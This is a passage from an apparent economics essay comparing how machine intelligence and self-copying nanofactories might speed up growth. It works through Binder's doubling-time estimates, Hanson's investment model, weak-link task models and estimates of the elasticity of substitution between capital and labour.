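| Assumption added | Growth per year (continuous rate) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
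| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume about half the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Today's economy makes too few machines to start at these rates. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double, then about two years to double again.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets producers choose among existing and historical methods, which cuts the maximum-growth doubling time to between four and eight months. They could, for example, do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Some would go back to old techniques. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers used less capital per ton than a 2017 mill with five, so it is the better choice when robots are cheap.

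Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker confirmation than it looks, because their work is not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first method, and Binder's series builds on Arnscheidt's earlier work.

All these figures also depend on machines that can do every job in the supply chain. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) specifies that if even one essential physical task can never be automated at a finite cost, people remain necessary however much computing power there is. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold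 before labour ran short. This would delay the labour shortage, provided the freed workers can do the remaining task.

### Objections to the fast doubling times

Davidson and Hadshar assume that the robots' owners reinvest everything. One of the two accepted that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming about 80 percent of output and reinvesting 20 percent, as they do now. Binder thinks people would reinvest more, because robots could staff extra factories, which are of little use today for lack of workers.

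But there must also be demand for the output. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that governments could use unlimited production for an arms race, or to remake the world to fit an ideology. The first commenter answered, reasonably, that these are special scenarios and not the normal extension of today's economy. Binder himself answers that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for three or four doublings before demand becomes a problem.

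Energy could also limit how fast factories copy themselves. A solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its copy, which takes today's panels far longer than a few days. Defenders of the fast estimates replied that physics doesn't require it to take that long. Duckweed, a small floating plant, lives on sunlight and can double in a day or two, and fusion might replace solar power. That is a fair answer for the nanotechnology stage, but energy would still limit robots that build today's panels.

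Another commenter predicted that the prices of energy and raw materials would soar as soon as robots needed more of them. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have not capped economic growth so far, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. Binder's figures support their reply in the case of metals. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77.

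Oil is harder to dismiss as a limit, since building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Binder calculates that an economy running on solar or nuclear power would double in about a year and a half. His solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which he has since agreed is not enough. He has also not examined chip factories separately, and concedes that his broad categories could hide a bottleneck there.

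The comparison with insects has a more basic weakness. von Arndt (2026), in *Exponentials and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that insects and bacteria double quickly only when surrounded by abundant resources. An industrial economy has to transport its resources, and shipping iron ore from Australia to Shanghai takes a month.

Binder's equation for delays shows how much this matters:

g = r × e^(−gL)

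Here r is the growth rate that machines could achieve without any delay, L is the delay in years before a new machine starts work, and g is the growth rate that results. A three-month delay lengthens a doubling time of ten and a half months only to about twelve and a half, but it lengthens a doubling time of one day to about three weeks. So nanofactories could keep doubling in days only if almost everything they needed was also available within days. Drexler's proposal to make goods from simple molecules of common elements would help, though someone would still have to supply energy and sites at the same pace.

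Machines could also be made smaller without molecular manufacturing. The engineer who proposed the "Autofac" commented on Binder's series that most industrial processes run five times as fast if the equipment is a fifth of the size. He calculated that a miniature economy of this kind would double in about five weeks, and it could then build full-sized goods. If he is right, robots could achieve part of the speed advantage that Davidson and Hadshar attribute only to the third stage.

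### From nanotechnology to AI

Writers at the Foresight Institute also argue that nanotechnology would speed up AI. They expect nanofactories to make computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper than today's. With such computers, engineers could build AI systems that design nanofactory products thousands of times faster than human teams, so progress in each technology would speed up the other. Taken literally, the claim about computers means at least a millionfold gain in computing per dollar. AI chips have been doubling in computing per dollar about every two years, and at that rate a millionfold gain would take about 40 years.

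In July 2000, contributors to the mailing-list thread where Hanson made his calculation about manufacturing were already disputing which technology would come first. Dan Fabulich (2000) started the thread with *No nanotech before AI*, which compared molecular assembly with ordinary construction. Builders already have beams, rivets and computer-controlled arms, yet no robot can take a pile of steel and a blueprint and put up a skyscraper. Fabulich thought a molecular assembler would leave people in the same position at a smaller scale. He expected nanotechnology without AI to advance at the pace of robotics, "unstoppably, but gradually".

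He also thought that copying a mind into a computer would almost certainly require nanotechnology, because something would have to take the brain apart and record it. That puts AI first, then nanotechnology, then emulated minds. The last step looks less certain now that researchers have mapped a fruit fly's brain without molecular machines.

John Clark posted six reasons why assembling atoms should need little intelligence, and Fabulich answered each one. Fabulich replied that steel beams, like atoms, are cheap and nearly identical, yet robots still don't build with them. Fabulich also argued that chemistry is much more complicated than Lego, and that Drexler's designs need many different parts because they use struts, levers and bearings instead of handling everything atom by atom.

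Chris Hibbert, another member of the list, expanded on Hanson's bridge example. A machine could build a car on any flat concrete pad, however complicated the car is inside, but a bridge builder has to decide where the road should connect and how much room to leave for ships.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on AI at the Singularity Institute, suggested that the first nanotechnology might not be fully automated. Teams of engineers would painstakingly assemble anything complicated, and the products would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram. Only computers would be worth making at those prices, but they might be powerful enough to produce AI by brute force. He expected prices to fall tenfold a year, which he called gradual, though at that rate a material that started at a million dollars a gram would reach a dollar a kilogram in nine years.

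Robert Bradbury agreed that a shortage of designs and trained engineers would slow progress, but he argued that nobody would pay a fortune for a tiny computer when many ordinary ones could do the same work. He also noted that nobody had produced an atomic-scale design for such a computer in the eight years since Drexler's *Nanosystems*.

Bradbury's objection has held up well. AI developers got their computing power from huge numbers of conventional chips, without molecular manufacturing. Those chips have nanoscale parts, though, so nanotechnology in today's ordinary sense has already helped to bring about AI.

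### Which technology would deserve the credit

If AI invented the nanofactory and growth then took off, people could credit either technology. Hanson could say that AI had caused the growth, since the nanofactory was one of its products. Hall could say that the economy had barely changed until machines began to copy themselves. Two tests help separate the contributions of AI and nanotechnology.

One test is to ask how the economy would grow with only one of the two technologies. With machine intelligence alone, Binder has the physical economy doubling every one to two years once it has reorganised, and output in Hanson's model doubles every 18 months. With household nanofactories alone, Freitas's figures imply that consumers could buy about 64 percent more after 20 years, growth that stops once the nanofactories have spread.

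That comparison is a little unfair to nanotechnology, because Binder counts physical output while Freitas's figures concern what people can buy. Nanofactories could expand physical capacity faster than Binder's robots if the nanofactories could copy themselves by fixed routines. But machine intelligence would also make services cheaper. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock for five years would cost about 70 cents an hour, before energy, repairs and computing, compared with the $30 an hour Binder assumes for a person.

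The other test is to remove one technology from each path and see whether growth stops. Without nanofactories, Davidson and Hadshar's robots would go on multiplying, but their doubling time would probably stop shrinking at some number of months or weeks. Without machine intelligence, the first two stages would never begin, and human researchers would have to invent the nanofactory at their usual pace. On the Foresight Institute's path, AI developers without nanofactories would have to wait for conventional chips to improve. Without AI, goods would still become cheap, but everything else would improve only as fast as human designers and service workers could manage. Growth on both paths therefore depends more on machine intelligence, while nanofactories mainly affect how soon growth speeds up and how fast it eventually gets.

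This result could change if ordinary robots proved unable to do some essential task that molecular machines could do, because nanofactories would then be just as necessary. If going from yearly to weekly doublings requires both technologies at once, neither test can divide the credit for that step between them.

The answer also depends on what kind of AI invents the nanofactory. A system that was brilliant at chemistry but could do few other jobs might design the first one, and nanofactories would keep multiplying even if the AI's owners then switched the system off. AI would deserve credit for bringing the invention forward, perhaps by centuries, but the result would still be the limited growth that nanofactories produce on their own, unless other AI systems also took over the design work and the services.

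## The argument that bottlenecks would hold back both

Robots or nanofactories could double in number in months or days only if everything else they needed kept pace. Many economists doubt that it would, and Hanson once did too. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he thought it unlikely that any single new technology could quickly make the world economy grow much faster.

### Hanson's test for a new technology

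Hanson treated growth as the outcome of a market for investment. Current technology makes many projects possible, some more profitable than others, and savers want a higher return before they will save more. Investors fund the most profitable projects first and stop when the next one would return less than savers require. The return on the least profitable project funded is the market rate.

Because people are impatient, savers ask for a return of a few percent a year over a wide range of saving. While this holds, growth is slow, and better technology mainly leads people to save more. Eventually saving nears a limit, after which better technology raises returns instead, and growth can become very fast.

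A few brilliant projects would do little for growth in the slow mode. Few investors hold a long-term right to a project, so rivals start on it as soon as they expect an ordinary return, even if waiting would yield more. When companies competed to supply the operating system for personal computers, for example, the large potential profit made them all try harder, and the competition used up the extra return. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may not affect growth at all if people see it coming. To raise growth, it has to improve the worst project that anyone undertakes, so it has to be useful almost everywhere.

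With Hanson's usual value for people's dislike of risk, his model has three equations:

r = p + g

r = i × A

g + n = s × A

Here r is the return investors receive, p is the rate at which savers discount the future (3 percent a year), and g is growth in consumption per person. A is the total return on the worst project. Investors keep a fraction i of that return, and other people get the rest, for example by copying an idea. Population grows at rate n, which was 1.4 percent in 1995, and s is the fraction of the world's capital that people use to make more capital. Hanson set i at one half, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The first row of the table is his estimate for 1995, and the others follow from his equations.

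| World growth per year | Capital used to make more capital | Return to investors | Total return on the worst project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 34% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 43% | 12% | 23% |
| 30% | 47% | 32% | 63% |
| 45% | 48% | 47% | 93% |

With these values, s can't exceed 50 percent, so nearly all of the extra growth in the lower rows has to come from better projects. For the world to grow by 30 percent a year, even the worst project anyone undertook would need a total return of more than 60 percent.

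Hanson thought many technologies together might slowly achieve this. He estimated that saving rose from 13 percent of its limit in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995, and would reach it around 2150 if the trend continued.

He doubted that a single technology could speed up economic growth sooner, because of bottlenecks. Most production needs land, energy, raw materials, several kinds of skilled labour, somewhere to put waste, access to customers and approval from regulators. Making electricity nearly free to generate would have only a minor effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but nobody could train people that fast to understand both computers and the businesses that might use them.

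### What changed in Hanson's argument

By about 2001 Hanson had a model in which machine workers raise growth to 45 percent a year. He still held to his test, but machine intelligence might pass it because labour goes into almost every project, including the worst. A cheap machine worker would improve a law office as well as a mine. Machine workers could also ease the bottleneck in his 1998 example, where the need to train people held back computers, because once one machine worker is trained, its owner can copy it.

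Nanofactories do worse on the same test, because they would help the mine but hardly the law office.

Savers' impatience also makes little difference to the later model. According to the 1998 equations, 45 percent growth requires a return to investors of about 47 percent. At that rate, the machine in his later example, which replaces a $45,000 worker, would be worth building once its price fell to about $55,000, rather than $100,000. If computer prices halve every two years, that further drop would take less than two years.

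The other bottlenecks are a bigger problem, because Hanson's assumptions remove most of their effect. His production formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so an input in fixed supply, such as land, slows growth but can never stop it. Producers can always make up for the shortage with more of everything else. The model does not show that real producers could do this with land or regulatory approval. In recent models of automation, economists usually assume that they could not.

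### Growth with weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They write that nanotechnology and 3D printing might someday automate all manufacturing, and that AI might do the same for many services.

In one model of automation, the economy needs many different tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation raises the machines' share of income, but machine-made goods also get cheaper, which lowers that share through the Baumol effect. In one example, the machines' share settles at about a third, even though people do a shrinking part of the work.

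Machines could take over nearly all tasks while growth stayed ordinary, provided they did so slowly enough. Suppose the elasticity is one half and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They would do half of all tasks after 70 years and 90 percent after 230, yet output per person would grow in the long run at only 2 percent a year. If they took over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year, long-run growth would be 20 percent a year.

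In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model of this type to American data. They call the scarce tasks weak links because total output can be no larger than the output of the scarcest one. Their main estimates use an elasticity of 0.3. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines. If producers had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

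That hypothetical resembles a world with nanofactories but no machine intelligence. Nanofactories would be vastly better than today's machines at making things, but machines already do much of that work, and people would still do most of their other jobs. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the past, improving machines at tasks they already do has never contributed much to growth for long.

Their measure of automation is weak, which they acknowledge by calling it "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks producers had automated each year. If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to as little as 0.1.

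Jones and Tonetti simulate two future paths. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace of private business. In the other, they improve as fast as machines have in the computer industry.

| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
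| If machines eventually do every task | No visible difference for 75 years, then explosive growth | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people must always do some tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

The last row uses their assumption that people get better at their work by 0.5 percent a year. On the slower path, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put that gain at 19 percent. The faster path starts at a rate of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are probably too early if automation has yet to speed up. The infinite income on that path also suggests that the model leaves out land and energy.

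*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a simple case for expecting a delay. A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times the transistors that people had access to in the 1970s, but the owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones accepts that AI may well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

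A permanent weak link can still allow a very large gain. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines become infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks and people always do the other 5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, their formula gives about 3.6 times the old output if the number of people on the remaining tasks stays the same. If people had originally been spread evenly over all tasks and everyone moved to the last 5 percent, output would rise by another factor of 20, to about 72 times its old level. That equals more than 200 years of growth at 2 percent a year. However, this would be a one-time rise in output rather than a permanent rise in its growth rate, and it assumes that displaced workers can do whatever jobs remain.

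### Ten-year estimates and physical work

The economist Daron Acemoglu has made a much more cautious estimate for AI over the next ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes how he combines evidence on which tasks AI can affect with estimates of the cost savings on each. He assumes that companies can profitably automate only a limited share of those tasks. He also expects smaller savings on complex work that depends on context, because most measured savings come from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. According to Jones and Tonetti, the result is less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and got 0.7 points.

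Over ten years, that is the difference between a gain of under 1 percent and one of about 7 percent. Acemoglu's calculation, like Hanson's for nanotechnology, multiplies a share of the economy by a saving, and it has the same weakness. Acemoglu starts by assuming that AI will do only some jobs, so his calculation is of little use for estimating the effect of machines that do most of them.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts from the opposite assumption, that machines could do any human task with enough computing power. He calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the quantity of that task or the value of an extra unit of it. In his model, machines eventually take over all bottleneck tasks, so bottlenecks affect the timing of growth but don't stop it. Wages settle at the cost of the computing that would replace a worker, and labour's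 share of income falls towards zero.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* drops the assumption that every kind of task takes about the same amount of computing to automate. According to Moravec's paradox, seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics or logic. In a numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines take over the mental work after about 11 years and the physical work after about 92.

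The 81-year gap depends heavily on that growth rate. If all computing grew as fast as the stock of Nvidia's AI chips, the gap would be about 19 years. In the example, output would keep growing by 10 percent a year even if physical jobs always needed human labour, because the production formula, like Hanson's, has an elasticity of substitution of 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.5 percent when some tasks always need people, mainly because they assume other tasks are poor substitutes for those tasks.

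### How fast organisations change

Machines might be able to do a job years before people allow them to. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

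Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they also consider transformative. Electricity's history supports expecting AI's effects to take time. According to a passage from Jones in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Thomas Edison's experiments with electric light were just beginning in the 1870s, and electrification took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. The blog post's writer, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, expects AI's largest effects to take a few decades too.

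Unlike electricity, though, machine intelligence might be able to reorganise a factory by itself. New companies could start with machine managers instead of waiting for existing companies to change. This reply is strongest where anyone can enter the market, and much weaker in medicine or law, where newcomers need permission.

Kapoor and colleagues ask how these delays might be shortened, including whether computer simulation could replace part of drug testing and how regulators might work faster. A government that wanted the growth badly enough could remove some of the bottlenecks, and competition with other governments would give it a reason to.

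### Which technology each bottleneck would hurt more

Nanofactories would run short of land sooner than machine workers would. If solar-powered nanofactories copied themselves every day, the land they needed would double every day. In a city where land makes up most of the price of a home, free building materials would not make homes cheap. Machine workers would also need power plants and data centres, but they could produce far more legal advice, teaching or software without taking up much more space. Land and other natural resources earn only a small share of income today, but that share would rise if people couldn't easily replace them.

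The energy bottleneck is less one-sided. Power plants, batteries and transmission lines are manufactured goods, so nanofactories could help expand the energy supply, while ordinary robots would have to build it at the slower pace Binder describes. In the long run both technologies would meet the same limit on waste heat. Freitas puts the limit at about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person. At Hall's figure of a kilowatt per kilogram, this could make about 88 tonnes of goods per person a year. If a machine worker also drew a kilowatt, the same heat would allow ten per person. Together they would work as many hours as about 40 full-time employees, which most people would find more useful than 88 tonnes of goods.

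Regulation would probably hurt nanotechnology more, because its benefits come through physical products and buildings, many of which need approval. Governments would also have good reason to restrict a household machine that could make weapons or copies of itself. A company can start using software in its own office with far less paperwork. But a broad political backlash would hurt machine intelligence more, since a law reserving jobs for people could cover most of the economy.

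Slow experiments are a greater obstacle to inventing nanofactories than to inventing machine intelligence. Chemists and engineers would have to build and test each generation of molecular tools, whereas AI developers can run many of their experiments on computers they already own. Robots fall somewhere in between, because they have to learn to work in real kitchens and building sites. Finished nanofactories would make some later experiments much quicker by producing new equipment overnight, but researchers running a drug trial would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

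Some customers will want a person to serve them however good the machines are. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. This preference directly limits only machine intelligence, because nanofactories would not replace teachers anyway. But without machine intelligence, people would still have to provide nearly all other services too, even with nanofactories.

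How much the need for human work slows growth again depends on substitution. Human service slows growth only somewhat in Hanson's model, but in Jones and Tonetti's, a few permanently human jobs are enough to end fast growth eventually, though it could last for years first.

### Whether automation could outrun the bottlenecks

The main reply to Jones and Tonetti is that weak links exist, but machines will take them over much faster than the two economists expect. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Automation strengthens two feedback loops: better technology in each sector speeds up research elsewhere, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising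 difficulty of finding new ideas.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change the conclusion if tasks are automated fast enough.

The argument depends mostly on that condition. The condition is compatible with the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which growth also depends on how quickly automation spreads, and with Jones and Tonetti's faster path, in which income becomes infinite unless people still do some tasks. These economists therefore disagree less about whether bottlenecks exist than about how long they would last. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on decades when people had to invent a new machine or program for almost every task. A general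 AI system could learn many tasks without a separate invention for each, which is a good reason to expect a faster pace than in the past, but not evidence that the pace would be fast enough for physical work.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way growth could keep accelerating. Companies use data to automate tasks, and more capital comes with more data. Either alone would produce only finite growth, but together they would make output infinite in a finite time. Machines and people may still need each other at any given moment, as in the weak-link models, but machines can do a growing range of tasks.

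Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040, somewhat above the figure in their March draft. The blog's writer expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the dispute largely to weak links.

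*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasts, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve. This suggests that better AI alone may not settle how much growth speeds up. Two people who agree about what an AI system can do could still expect very different growth if one of them thinks a few kinds of essential work would stay scarce.

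There is no equivalent reply for nanotechnology unless it comes with machine intelligence. Davidson and colleagues rely on automation spreading to new tasks, including research, and a nanofactory would not spread automation that way, no matter how fast it copied itself.

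## What happens when one input becomes almost free

Nanofactories would make goods much cheaper, including the equipment that every other industry uses, though they might not automate new tasks. How much people would gain depends largely on two elasticities of substitution, one between the cheap goods and everything else and one between equipment and workers. The worked examples here are original illustrations with round numbers, not published forecasts.

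### One cheap sector

Suppose a sector with a share s of spending becomes free, and its workers and machines find equally productive uses elsewhere. If the elasticity e between this sector's goods and everything else is below 1, real income rises by a factor of:

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))

Let s be 10 percent, about the share of manufacturing in US output. When e is close to 0, people want the free goods only in fixed proportion to other things, so they gain just the resources that the sector used to absorb. The factor is then 1 ÷ 0.9, a gain of 11 percent. When e is 0.5, the factor is (1 ÷ 0.9)², a gain of 23 percent. About half of this comes from the released resources, and the rest comes from people using more of the free goods in place of costlier things.

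With an elasticity of 1 or more, a free sector would make people infinitely rich, so the calculation needs a price above zero. The table uses a 100-fold price fall, the fall Freitas assumed for durable goods. It compares a sector that has 10 percent of spending with one that has 60 percent, which is roughly the share American consumers spend on services in his figures.

| Elasticity | Real income if the 10 percent sector gets 100 times cheaper | That sector's share of spending afterwards | Real income if the 60 percent sector gets 100 times cheaper |
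|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.11 times | 0.1% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.21 times | 1.1% | 4.7 times |
| 1 | 1.58 times | 10% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10.9 times | 92% | 60 times |

A small share predicts a small gain well in the first two rows but very badly in the last. But at an elasticity of 2, manufacturing would have to take over nearly all spending, and its share has been falling for decades. The larger sector also gives the larger gain at every elasticity, so easy substitution alone does not reverse Hanson's ranking of the two technologies.

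These are all level effects. If the price kept falling, growth could stay higher, but only up to a limit. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus examines whether computing could make growth explode. He concludes that, with elastic demand, growth in consumption rises towards the productivity growth of the fast sector but never exceeds it.

### Cheap capital goods

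Hanson's calculation in 2000 covered only the machines and buildings that manufacturers use. Nanofactories would also make scanners for hospitals and tractors for farms, so a fairer calculation would assume that capital goods become cheap in every industry.

In the standard growth model, people save a fixed fraction of output and spend it on capital goods, which gradually wear out. Let capital earn a third of income, and let capital goods become 100 times cheaper. If the elasticity between capital and labour is 1, output grows with the cube root of the capital stock. A stock 100 times as large would raise output 4.6-fold. The extra output pays for still more capital, and the economy settles with 1,000 times as much capital and 10 times as much output. In general, if capital's share is a and capital goods become q times cheaper, long-run output rises by a factor of:

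q^(a/(1 − a))

With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by at most 50 percent, however cheap the capital goods are. A hospital with free scanners still needs people to run them and read the images. For any elasticity σ below 1, the limit is:

(1 − a)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Long-run output if capital goods get 100 times cheaper | Long-run output if they become free |
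|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 5.2 times | 38 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 1.25 | About 1,150 times | No limit |

The elasticity also determines how income is split between capital and wages. At 0.5, capital's share drops from a third to about 0.3 percent, because machines become so plentiful that an extra one is worth almost nothing.

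For elasticities up to 1, this too is a level effect unless capital goods keep getting cheaper. Above 1, a single large price fall can be enough to raise growth permanently. At an elasticity of 1.25, once capital goods are more than 243 times cheaper, the capital stock keeps growing forever without further invention. Advocates of nanofactories would then be right that cheap manufacturing transforms growth on its own.

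### Labour that can be built like capital

Machine intelligence would let investors build workers as they build other machines. Adding wear and tear to the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek use for this case, and counting machine workers as capital, gives:

growth = s × A − d

Here s now means the fraction of output that people save, A is yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If people save half of output, each unit of capital produces its own value in a year, and a tenth of capital wears out each year, then growth is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.1, or 40 percent a year, and the economy doubles in 1.7 years.

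The equation also describes today's economy if A is much smaller. Hanson used the same accounting in 1998, with people's skills counted as capital. For 1995, he put the total return on capital before depreciation at 15 percent a year, the fraction of capital making more capital at 56 percent, and depreciation at 5 percent. That gives the actual growth rate of 3.4 percent. For 1750, his figures for the return and the fraction were 11 and 49 percent, which give 0.4 percent. Growth rose about eightfold while the return rose by four points and the fraction by seven, because depreciation had offset nearly all the new capital made in 1750.

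The result is just as sensitive in the other direction. If A is 0.5 and people save only 20 percent of output, growth is zero. Machines that can do every job don't guarantee fast growth if they are expensive and their owners spend most of the proceeds.

Fast factories could change that. If they raised A tenfold, growth would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.1, or 490 percent a year as a continuous rate, and the economy would double in about 52 days. The table shows the effect of each technology alone and of both together, assuming output per worker would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

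| | People still do their present work | Machines can do all work |
|---|---|---|
| Capital goods at today's cost | 2% growth, doubling in 35 years | 40% growth, doubling in 1.7 years |
| Capital goods ten times cheaper | A one-time gain of 45% (elasticity 0.5) or 3.2-fold (elasticity 1), then 2% growth | 490% growth, doubling in 52 days |

Each technology increases the other's effect on growth by removing what limits it. Without machine workers, each extra factory adds less than the last, because the number of people available to work in them stays the same. Without fast factories, machine workers and their equipment take longer to build. Once machines can do every job, a tenfold fall in the cost of new machines lets the same savings buy ten times as many, and all of them are useful.

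Both the machine workers and the equipment would have to get cheaper. If robots and computers made up half the cost of capital and only the other half became ten times cheaper, A would rise from 1 to 1.8 and the economy would double in about ten months. Nanofactories should be able to make robots and computers, but they would not produce the software.

Land slows this process. Suppose land earns 5 percent of income and has an elasticity of 1 with other inputs. The 40 percent growth rate then falls to about 25 percent after the stock of capital has grown a thousandfold, and to 15 percent after it has grown a millionfold. In the long run, growth depends on technical progress again, but with a much larger multiplier. Trammell and Korinek give the formula:

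growth = technical progress ÷ (1 − share of inputs that can accumulate)

Raising that share from 33 to 95 percent turns 1 percent technical progress into 20 percent growth instead of 1.5 percent. But if the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is only 0.5, output can't rise more than 20-fold without better technology or more land. A 20-fold rise equals 151 years of growth at 2 percent, so even this pessimistic case allows a long boom.

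### When machines can do most jobs but not all

Machines may be able to do most jobs long before they can do all of them. The task model of Aghion and colleagues shows how the two technologies would combine in the meantime. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and no other technical progress, their formula becomes:

1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L

Y is output, b is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. Suppose that machines start with half of the tasks and a third of income, that they do new tasks as well as old ones, and that people save a fixed fraction of income.

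| Change | Long-run output |
|---|---|
| Machines get 100 times cheaper but still do only half of the tasks | 1.5 times |
| Machines become able to do 90 percent of tasks but cost as much as before | 1.5 times |
| Both | 37 times |

If machines become cheap but no more capable, people still have to do half the tasks, and their labor limits output. If machines become more capable but no cheaper, savers can't afford enough of them to do every task they could, so machines do only 75 percent of the tasks. If machines become both cheap and more capable, they are plentiful, and all the workers can concentrate on the last tenth of the tasks.

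In this example, machines that could do every task would raise output by only half if people saved as before. If they saved at least a third more, the stock of machines would grow without limit. They probably would save more, because the return on a machine would more than double.

### Self-copying factories on their own

The strongest support for Hall's view that self-copying factories could transform growth on their own comes from Trammell and Korinek's scenario in which machines replace people in making capital goods but not consumer goods. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in the consumer sector is exactly 1, and machines earn a third of that sector's income, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines.

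When the stock grows by 40 percent a year, consumption grows by 13 percent. When factories are ten times as productive and the stock grows by 490 percent, consumption grows by 163 percent a year and doubles in about five months. In both cases, people would keep earning two thirds of the income from the consumer sector.

If the elasticity is 0.5, consumption rises by 50 percent in total and then stops rising, even if the factories copy themselves every hour. At 0.9, consumption can rise 38-fold before it levels off. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and the advocates of nanofactories is therefore about how useful an almost unlimited supply of equipment would be to a fixed number of people. Trammell and Korinek set this special case aside because it depends so heavily on an elasticity of exactly 1.

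### Estimates of the two elasticities

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to explain why so many models use a value of 1.

Gechert and colleagues think this average is much too high, partly because of publication bias. A study with noisy data needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance, so if researchers and journals prefer significant results, the noisiest studies will tend to report the largest estimates. Gechert and colleagues found this pattern, and correcting for it reduced the average to 0.5. They then gave more weight to studies that compared industries instead of countries and that used data on the return to capital as well as wages. That reduced the figure to 0.3, with a 95 percent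 upper limit of 0.6.

If capital goods cost a hundredth as much, long-run output would rise by 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 79 percent at 0.6, both far below the tenfold rise at an elasticity of 1. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective. But a few years earlier, Nordhaus concluded that the overall elasticity was near 1 and could not be reliably distinguished from 1 using the data.

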